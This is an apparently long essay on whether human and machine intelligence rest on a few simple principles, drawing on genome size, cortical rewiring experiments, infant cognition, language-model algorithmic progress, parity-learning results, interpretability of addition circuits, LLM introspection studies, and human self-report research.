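Nielsen's estimate showed that the human genome is far too small to list every connection between the brain's nerve cells. Its 3.1 billion base pairs hold two bits each, or about 775 megabytes in total. The brain has roughly 100 trillion of these connections, called synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them.

The tiny roundworm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. It has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of which cell connects to which would take up less than a thousandth of its genome. The human genome has to encode general rules instead, such as one that makes all cells of a certain type grow towards a certain chemical. A single rule like that can place millions of synapses, which experience then adjusts.

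But the genome has room for a great many rules. One per cent of it is still nearly 8 megabytes, the size of a program of roughly 190,000 lines. If each of the specialised mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby believe in took a thousand lines, 190 of them would fit. One per cent may also be too low. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8% of human DNA, which suggests that at least this much is useful. That is over 60 megabytes, though much of it serves parts of the body other than the brain.

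The DNA sequence is 775 megabytes, but that is not a strict limit on everything inborn, because the genome also needs a cell to read it. The egg supplies the machinery that turns DNA into proteins, and the laws of chemistry determine how those proteins fold. Any description can leave out information that its language already contains, and here the cell acts as the language. The information left out of the genome probably has little to do with thinking, because yeast and oak trees use much the same machinery and have no brains.

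Byrnes points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, but it could still have allowed many small adjustments to the brain. A 2005 comparison of the two genomes found about 35 million single-letter differences, roughly half of which would have arisen on the human side. Most probably do nothing, but if only one in a thousand affected the brain, there would be about 17,500 such changes. Research by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel supports Byrnes better. She found that the human brain has about as many nerve cells as expected for a primate brain of its size. Evolution may therefore have mostly enlarged a design that already worked, although that design could itself be complicated.

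### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle found that the cells in a thin vertical column of a cat's cortex mostly respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He proposed in a 1978 essay that columns everywhere in the cortex do the same basic job, and that an area is visual or auditory mainly because of what it is connected to. Two years later A. J. Rockel and colleagues counted the nerve cells in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex in five species, from mouse to human. Nearly every area had about 110 cells per strip, but the primary visual cortex of monkeys and humans had about two and a half times as many. Later counts were less uniform, and in 2008 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of cells under a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species.

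Similar anatomy is only suggestive, since similar circuits can do different things with different settings. Giving a piece of cortex input it doesn't normally receive is more informative. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT did this by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the brain's hearing pathway. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that many cells in the auditory cortex of these animals responded to lines at particular angles. Cells that preferred similar angles lay close together, as they do in normal visual cortex, though in a less orderly arrangement.

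Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then used behavior to test what such ferrets experience. They rewired only one half of each animal's brain, then trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a flash of light shown only to the normal half. When they later showed the light to the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The animals apparently treated signals from the auditory cortex as sight, although it was less sharp than normal vision.

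Blindness provides a similar test in people. Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who read Braille expertly until strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. Afterwards her sense of touch was normal, but she could no longer read Braille. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Recordings of clicks with echoes produced more activity in the men's primary visual cortex than recordings with the echoes removed. Two sighted men showed no such difference.

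*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the ferrets and the echolocators to argue that nearly all mental algorithms are learned. On this view, the only inborn parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture, and a small library of simple circuits.

Tamar Makin and the neurologist John Krakauer disputed this reading of the experiments in 2023. They argued that an injury or the loss of a sense changes the strength of inputs and abilities a brain area already had, rather than giving the area a new job. The speed of some changes supports their view. Lotfi Merabet and colleagues had sighted volunteers learn Braille while blindfolded for five days, and the volunteers' visual cortex began responding to touch. The response disappeared within a day of removing the blindfold, which is too fast for the brain to have grown new long-distance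 connections and lost them again.

Makin and Krakauer's argument is a good reason not to describe the cortex as a blank sheet. It is less of a problem for the idea of a common algorithm, because a visual area that can help with touch after five days is hardly limited to vision. However, sight and touch both involve finding patterns across a surface, so one algorithm might handle both but not language. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to the meaning and structure of sentences, which suggests that the algorithm has a wider range.

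Kimberly Siletti and colleagues analysed more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the human brain and sorted them into 461 groups by which genes were active. They found an especially wide variety of nerve cells in the midbrain and hindbrain, which are much older than the cortex and control things like breathing, hunger and fear. A fairly uniform learner in the cortex may therefore depend on a complicated set of inborn drives that determine what it learns about.

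### What newborns can already do

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with a few separate systems of "core knowledge" for objects, agents, number and space, and perhaps for social partners. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it with a screen, and then placed a second doll behind the screen while they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two, as if they had expected two. A 2017 meta-analysis of this experiment and its successors, covering 550 infants, found a small but reliable effect.

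Babies can learn a lot in five months, so tests on newborns are better evidence that the knowledge is inborn. Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 syllables to babies who were on average 49 hours old. The babies then looked longer at pictures with as many objects as there had been syllables.

Experimenters can control an animal's experience much more strictly. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving dots. The chicks tended to approach dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen, but they were just as attracted to dots that moved like a cat. Chicks are evidently born with only a crude sense of what kind of thing to stay near, and they have to learn what their own mother looks like.

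Other inborn skills are more elaborate. Oldfield mice dig a long burrow with an escape tunnel, even when raised in laboratory cages, while the closely related deer mice dig a short burrow without one. Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed the two species and found that burrow length in the descendants depended on about three regions of the genome, and the escape tunnel on one other. A theory of many mechanisms predicts that a separate piece of behaviour will have its own genetic basis, as the escape tunnel does.

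The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most of what animals do comes from inborn wiring of this kind, and that AI researchers overrate learning. The instructions for this wiring must fit through what he calls a "genomic bottleneck", because each generation passes on only a small genome. The genome must therefore hold compact rules for building circuits and leave out the details. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks by using a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one, given only a label for each of the two cells that a weight connects. This method compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and some of the regenerated networks performed nearly as well without any training as the fully trained originals.

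This weakens Byrnes's argument from the size of the genome, since even a small genome could be full of compressed skills.

Inborn knowledge and a general learner can also work together to produce something that looks like a module. Monkeys, like people, have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised macaques whose keepers always wore masks, so that the monkeys never saw a face. The monkeys developed areas that responded to hands, but no face patches. Seeing faces is therefore necessary for a face patch to form, though something inborn may influence where it forms or make young monkeys look at faces. Spelke's list of inborn systems is short, with only four or five. If each system mostly guides attention or supplies a starting assumption, such as that hidden objects continue to exist, it is more like one of Goyal and Bengio's inductive biases than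 one of Cosmides and Tooby's complete mechanisms.

### A short program and a large network

The program that trains a language model is easier to examine than the brain's learning algorithm, which nobody can read out of the genome. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanoGPT, a program that trains a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 300 lines of code define the network and about 300 train it, for a total of 24 kilobytes at forty characters a line. The trained network has 124 million weights, which take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes each, about 20,000 times the size of the program.

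Almost all the extra information comes from the training text, which is about 9 billion tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A computer could in principle reproduce the weights exactly from the program, the text and the random numbers that set the initial weights. The learned content is therefore complex even though the learning algorithm is simple.

Those 600 lines rely on a large software library, much as a genome relies on a cell. But in February 2026 Karpathy released microgpt, a program of about 200 lines that needs no such library. It trains a network of about 4,000 weights to generate plausible names. The library mostly speeds up the calculations, and microgpt could train a much larger network if a few numbers were changed and it ran for an impractically long time. The program is about 8 kilobytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of the human genome.

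GPT-2 has little general intelligence, however, and today's models need far more than this 600-line program. Their developers add training by reward, carefully prepared data and a lot of code to coordinate thousands of chips. By one common estimate, children hear at most 100 million words by the age of 13, while the small version of GPT-2 needs billions and still writes worse than they do. Brains must have some advantage that the program lacks. It could be inborn knowledge, a better learning algorithm, or the experience of seeing and handling the things that words refer to.

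### A few ideas or many small ones

The history of language models gives some idea of how many separate inventions a capable learner needs. Researchers usually measure an invention by how much computation it saves, so a method that matches the old one with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the total gain over about nine years at roughly 20,000-fold. The Transformer, the network design that nearly all LLMs have used since 2017, contributed only a sevenfold gain. Because gains multiply, it would take about five gains of that size to reach the total. The rest seemed to come from a long series of other improvements.

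In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those other improvements experimentally. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one feature at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the network then needed. Most features saved less than half the computation. Together, the features and the switch to the Transformer reduced computation by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

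The researchers then trained networks of different sizes and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 implies a 352-fold gain. A correction in 2022 added a further 3.7-fold gain, after DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues included added about 2.6-fold combined. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

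Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this result to explain why progress had looked so steady. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger networks, the measured gain over the LSTM would still have grown every year. Byrnes guesses that other improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction, amount to about a tenfold gain.

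The larger of the two changes affects how a model combines information. An LSTM must compress whatever it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer lets each word draw directly on any earlier one. So the most valuable known invention in language models was a single general mechanism for combining information, rather than a set of special connections between subjects. This is some evidence that integration can have a simple basis, at least within a text.

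The 88% depends on a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the trend covers about five orders of magnitude more computation than the experiments did. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and did not test changes to the data. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists many features of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues left out, such as new ways of dividing a network into hundreds of specialised parts. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. Together, 38 gains of 1.2-fold would make about a thousandfold gain.

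Better data may matter more than any of these inventions. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining seven published training recipes, from 2019 to 2025, with seven collections of text from the same years. Newer text produced a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. All the recipes were for Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the Transformer itself, the largest known invention. The networks were also small, and small networks benefit most from carefully filtered text. Even so, the result suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data rather than a better learning algorithm.

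The most recent figures show rapid progress but don't separate its causes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If training budgets have grown so little, older inventions that help more at larger scales can explain little of the recent progress, so newer ideas, better data, or both must have contributed. One candidate is training models to reason at length before answering, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to a tenfold increase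 in computation, according to one estimate.

Even dozens of new ideas would not make the algorithm long. If each of those 38 small gains took a hundred lines of code, they would add 3,800 lines, which is 2% of what fits in 1% of the genome. Most of the features that Gundlach and colleagues tested also weren't essential, since a network lacking one of them could still learn with more computation. The choice between the two camps described earlier depends partly on whether small changes to a design's settings destroy its intelligence. In small Transformers, at least, they usually don't. Large networks are more sensitive to such changes, and Patel and Han think many inventions were valuable mainly because they stopped training from breaking down as networks grew, so an invention that saves little computation in a small network may still be essential in a large one.

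## Whether the principles can be learned from human data

The programs that train language models are short, and nearly all of what the models learn comes from text, so their abilities depend partly on what text can teach. Even if people's abilities rest on a few principles, including one for joining those abilities together, training on human writing could fail to produce a principle in three ways. The text may not show which principle people used, just as a column of correct sums doesn't show whether the writer carried digits or counted on her fingers. The text may imply the principle, but the model may not learn it. Or the model may learn the principle but use it only in situations like the ones it learned from.

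Each failure has a different remedy. If the text fits several principles, researchers need other data, such as the brain recordings that Mineault, Griffiths and Escola want to collect. If training misses the principle, they need a better training method, and if the model learns it but doesn't apply it, the model needs more varied practice. In the first case, an engineer may not care which principle the model learns as long as its answers are right, but a scientist who wants to know how people think will.

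The argument against human data needs the principles to be hard to infer from the products of thought. Some very simple rules are.

### A simple rule that training can't find

In one example of what mathematicians call a parity problem, someone secretly chooses ten lights from a row of 100, and a bell rings whenever an odd number of those ten are on. A learner sees many random settings of the lights, hears whether the bell rings each time, and has to learn to predict it. The rule takes one line to state, but there are about 17 trillion possible rules of this kind, one for each way to choose ten of the 100 lights.

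Each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules. After 44 examples, about one wrong rule is likely to be left, and ten more will almost certainly eliminate it. A learner that could check every rule would therefore need very little data.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by checking every rule. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. This works well when a partly right rule predicts better than a wrong one, but here it doesn't. Suppose a learner has identified nine of the ten lights and has one wrong light in place of the tenth. It mispredicts the bell whenever exactly one of those two lights is on, which is half the time, so it does no better than a coin toss.

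*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves a matching result about the gradient, the signal that tells the network which way to change its weights. With high probability, the gradient is almost the same whichever rule determines when the bell rings, and using a bigger network doesn't help.

Networks can solve smaller versions of the puzzle. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) describes networks whose accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then suddenly jumps, although their weights had been improving slightly all along. But with n lights, k of them secret, the number of training steps grows roughly as n^k. Finding ten secret lights among 100 would take around 10^20 steps.

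Algebra makes the same puzzle easy. Give each light an unknown number, 1 if it is one of the secret ten and 0 if it isn't. Each example then shows whether the unknowns for the lit lights add up to an odd or an even number. With slightly more than 100 examples, a computer can solve these equations in about a million steps, using the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024) explain in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that such methods compare examples with one another, whereas a network in ordinary training treats each example separately and learns from the average.

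So networks can represent the rule, and the difficulty comes from the usual way of training them. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if someone chooses the starting weights very carefully and the network learns from only a few examples at a time. The algebra also fails if the bell sometimes rings by mistake, because the equations then contradict one another. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that no known method is fast for such noisy data when the secret set is large.

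### Learning from intermediate steps

Now suppose each example also shows some working. It gives the answer (odd or even) for the first two secret lights, then for the first three, and so on up to ten. For the first step, the learner only has to find the right pair among 4,950. Each later step adds one light to the previous answer, so it has at most 98 possibilities. In total, the learner has to check at most 5,706 possibilities instead of 17 trillion, and if it has got three steps right, it has made measurable progress.

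*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved that such steps make parity learnable for an older kind of network. Kim and Suzuki extended the proof to a simple Transformer, which needed only a single update with the steps, while gradient training without them would take an impractical number of updates if the gradients were even slightly inaccurate.

Experiments support this. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small Transformers trained on written steps got every parity right for inputs of 8 to 256 bits. Those trained only on the answers reached 66% accuracy at 8 bits and stayed at 50% for longer inputs. Networks that wrote no steps but received feedback on each partial answer during training succeeded in 15 of 18 runs. The feedback on partial answers evidently matters more than writing out the steps.

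A network that has learned to solve a problem using intermediate steps can later solve it without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer network that first learned to compute the parity of 16 bits out of 30 with every step visible. The researchers then blanked out half of the remaining steps at a time. The network's errors rose briefly after each cut, then fell, and by the end it gave the right answer every time from the bits alone. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that even a simplified network with one layer can do this.

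These results suggest why it might matter that people can't describe how they think, though they come from artificial puzzles and nobody has shown that the same holds for minds. If the walker in the hills could write down how she brought the map and the promise together, a model could learn the steps one at a time. If she can't, her writing contains only the situation and the decision, like the lights and the bell. A model might then be unable to learn a principle even if it were short and influenced every page of the data.

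Parity is an extreme case, however, because learning most of the rule improves predictions no more than learning none of it. In ordinary decisions, learning part of the rule helps. A model that had learned only that people tend to keep their promises would predict the walker better than a model that hadn't, even if it hadn't learned how she weighed a promise against a distance. Training could then build on that partial rule.

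Descriptions of the steps can also be fairly rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a model on parities of 50 bits, with the working shown in only a quarter of the examples. After the model had learned to predict this text, its most likely response was a guess with no working, which was right half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers, and its accuracy soon rose to 100%.

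The model showed its working in about a quarter of its attempts and got those right, but only half of its bare guesses were right. If training keeps only the correct attempts, the odds of showing the working double. If only one example in 1,000 had included the working, about ten doublings would have made it as common as guessing. But reward can't strengthen steps that a model never produces, because there are no attempts containing them to keep.

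A model may also find the right steps by luck, but this quickly becomes unlikely as the number of steps grows. Someone who guesses 20 yes-or-no steps will get them all right about once in a million attempts. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that ordinary reward training fails on long chains of parities for this reason, and that revealing part of the correct reasoning makes them learnable.

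Training on easy problems can substitute for showing a model the steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a simple Transformer that had to follow a path through a network of points and was rewarded only for the right final answer. They proved that if enough of the training problems are short, it learns to trace the path one point at a time and can then follow longer paths than it trained on. Without short problems, learning becomes infeasible.

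People face many easy decisions as well as hard ones, and they write about both. The lack of a description therefore matters most for a principle that has no easy cases and where being partly right earns no credit. Nobody knows whether the principle that joins human abilities is like that.

### Orbits without gravity

Training can also miss a principle because something else predicts the data just as well. Newton worked out the law of gravity partly from regularities in the recorded positions of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on similar data, the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems outside its training data.

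To find out whether it had learned anything like gravity, they trained it further on some true values of the force between planet and sun and had it predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none was Newton's. In one of them the force was the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance made no difference at all.

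Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the training data, so only the distance still varied within a system. This addresses the possible objection that nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and found that the original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels. It had to learn from scratch which labels stood for neighbouring positions, and because it had only partly succeeded, it could hardly measure distances, let alone forces.

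The researchers therefore gave a new network ordinary numbers, and added small errors to the positions in training so that it would learn to correct its own mistakes. This network used up to 100 past positions to infer the orbit's elliptical shape, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, and then continued the curve. When the researchers gave it only the last two positions, its internal activity matched the gravitational force almost exactly.

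The network that used ellipses had learned what its task rewarded. It made the better predictions because a small error in one position has less effect on a curve based on a hundred positions. Newton's law is more valuable than Kepler's ellipses because it also covers tides and falling apples, but that doesn't help a learner that only sees planets orbiting suns. Human text covers far more kinds of situation than a table of orbits, which should favour general principles, though it is hard to say how strongly.

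Restricting the network to two positions is an inductive bias of the kind that Goyal and Bengio recommend. It builds in only the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past, and nothing about gravity. The result therefore supports their view that a small, general assumption can determine what a learner finds in its data. But Liu and colleagues chose this assumption because they already knew the law, and they knew to look for forces inside the network. Nobody knows the principles of thought well enough to choose an assumption or examine a network in this way.

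### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a fixed time limit, and choose the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data as efficiently as the program's predictions allow. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that makes the sum of these two terms smallest. The second term measures how much still looks random to a learner with that time limit.

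Encryption shows that a learner may get very little from data produced by a simple rule. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that can stretch a secret key of, for example, 256 bits into a million bits that look like coin tosses. The output has a short description, because the program and the key reproduce it exactly. But if the generator is secure, as cryptographers believe the good ones are, no learner with realistic computing power can find any pattern in the output. The output's epiplexity is therefore close to zero, and almost all of the million bits count as random.

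Simple rules can also produce more structure than they contain. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to a few rules about their neighbours. A computer with unlimited time could predict the grid by applying the rules, but a learner with less time would do better by studying the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. The learner's best program may be much longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues say something similar about AlphaZero, whose large network came entirely from the short rules of a game and a short training procedure.

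Even if a simple principle produces human thought, a model that learns from human text may not learn that principle. The Game of Life seems a better comparison for text than encrypted data, since models clearly learn a great deal from text. An LLM might predict people very well using thousands of regularities that follow from a principle it hasn't learned. LLMs could then have the many mechanisms Minsky described, even if people have the simple core Byrnes proposes. Such a model might be just as useful to an engineer, at least until it was used in a situation where the regularities no longer held.

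### Methods that nobody taught

Networks often find methods that nobody described to them. To predict a text, a model may have to reproduce part of the process that generated it. Anthropic's researchers give an example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of studies of what happens inside language models. A table of astronomical measurements lists when each observation began and ended, and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The next begins at minute 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts that it will end at minute 45, which takes addition, although the table contains no instruction to add. The internal component that helps here also helps the model add 36 and 59 and work out the year of a scientific journal from its volume number.

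Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model adds by following several routes at once, unlike the method taught in school. For 36 + 59, one route estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Other models add using different unusual methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models arrange numbers along a helix, shaped like a spiral staircase, and add by rotating, much like moving a clock hand forward. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also represents numbers as positions on circles.

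In Yudkowsky's parable about addition, machines could only look up sums because nobody had understood the rule. Claude looks up the last digit from memory, as many people do, but it found the rest of its method without anyone explaining it.

Training fails with the hundred lights but succeeded with addition, probably because each route to the sum improves the model's predictions even before the other exists. One route gives the last digit, which rules out about nine tenths of the possible answers, and the other gives the rough size, which also rules out most of them.

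There is some reason to think that the principles of human thought are also useful when only partly in place. They evolved, and evolution works mostly by small changes that are each useful on their own. At least one path to the human way of joining abilities must therefore have brought benefits along the way. But those benefits were to survival, and the same path might bring little benefit to a system that only has to predict text.

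Training by reward can go further than imitation because it strengthens whatever works, whether or not a person ever wrote it down. The mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, show how far systems that began with human text can reach. They are much weaker evidence of how those systems work. A model could have found those proofs with a principle that people also use, or with many known techniques and an enormous amount of search, and the finished proofs would look the same.

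### Knowing a principle without applying it

A model may have learned a principle and still not use it where it applies. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three LLMs from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), all of which had been trained on plenty of physics. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without any hint that these numbers were forces, and had to predict the other 440. Multiplying each known number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives roughly the same result every time, which would have let the model work out the rest, but most of the predictions were poor.

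Newer models may do better, and people might not think of gravity either if they saw only a list of unexplained numbers. But these models didn't apply the principle to the problem, even though the human text they were trained on contained it in words and in equations.

The forum post *What LLMs lack*, written around the time of GPT-4.5, treats this as a general weakness in how LLMs combine what they know and traces it to the design of the Transformer. Its example is a model that might beat you at chess but couldn't teach you the game, because most of what it says about a position is nonsense. Sutskever similarly complains that models generalise much worse than people. The addition component in Claude is a counterexample, since it works in arithmetic, astronomy and citations. Models evidently can apply one skill in many settings, but not reliably.

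This failure comes closest to the problem of joining abilities. More text about gravity would hardly have helped, because the models had already learned the law. They needed to identify it as relevant, much as Fodor's householder has to realise that a stopped lift explains his sour milk.

### What models can report about themselves

The arithmetic study suggests that if a model did find the principles of intelligence, we couldn't learn them simply by asking it. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums directly, and the two skills developed separately.

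A commenter on *What LLMs lack* argues more generally that training on text teaches a model to answer questions about its thinking as a person would, which discourages the true answer wherever the model works differently from a person.

Several experiments have tested whether models have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They added this pattern to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it did and named the concept correctly. It reported the injection immediately, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from words it had already written.

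In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the model may only have noticed something unusual, rather than detected the injection. In the original test, something was unusual exactly when there had been an injection, so both explanations predicted the same answers. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity directly. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after being told how to tell the difference. They couldn't repeat the test on Claude, because only Anthropic has access to its internals.

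Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict features of their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input did just as well, so the models may have been judging the text and not themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared a model's guesses about its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, with another model's guesses from the same sentences. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at judging themselves than at judging others.

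Other results are positive. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model drew on something an observer couldn't see. The survey describes the overall evidence as mixed.

Training seems to help models explain how they work. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to explain their internal processes better than other models could, even when the other model was more capable. The researchers had to examine those processes first so that they could reward accurate explanations. This method could eventually produce a large collection of checked descriptions of how a mind reaches its answers, which ordinary human writing lacks. But the descriptions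 would be of a model's mind, which might work quite differently from a person's.

*Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper, argues that even accurate reports would not amount to introspection, because LLMs have no subject that persists through the process and rely on evidence that would support the same judgement about another system. An engineer who only wants to know how a model works could ignore this objection, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn from LLMs what makes a mind one self. In the experiments so far, researchers have also asked about only one thing at a time, such as a single concept, setting or computation. They haven't asked how a model combines several abilities to make one decision, which is also what the walker in the hills couldn't explain.

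## What people can and cannot report about how they think

The woman in the hills is an invented example, so she is not evidence that real people can't describe how their abilities combine. Psychologists have tested people's reports about their own thinking for decades, but they have mostly asked about the reason for a choice, such as why she turned back, or the steps of a skill, such as how she reads contour lines. To describe how her abilities combine, she would have to explain how a distance on paper and a promise to her brother came to affect the same decision. She might be able to give one of these reports but not the others.

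### Reasons for a choice

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge is a stocking experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

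Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain why they felt or acted as they did, they rely on a theory about what usually causes such feelings or actions. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one she strongly disliked was there.

Another of their experiments is closer to the walker's sudden memory of her promise. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

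People are no better at reporting where the idea that solved a problem came from. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, two cords hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both, and the task was to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be no help, and all of them credited that instead.

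Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also accept that people are often right. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how each fact had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, but between −0.31 and 0.14 for ratings of liking, sympathy and flexibility.

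Other people, who had seen only a brief summary of each fact, guessed its effects about as accurately as the readers did. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard is sensible, but the study only weakly supports their pessimism, because each correlation is based on just five facts. With so few data points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with almost any true value.

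It is also unclear what the shoppers got wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. If a shopper said that the last pair felt softer, it may really have felt softer to her. She would then have described her experience correctly without knowing what caused it. And because some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, nobody can tell whether its position decided any particular shopper's choice.

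In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such rounds (13%), and in no more than 26% by the most generous count. They did not notice more often when the two faces were less alike.

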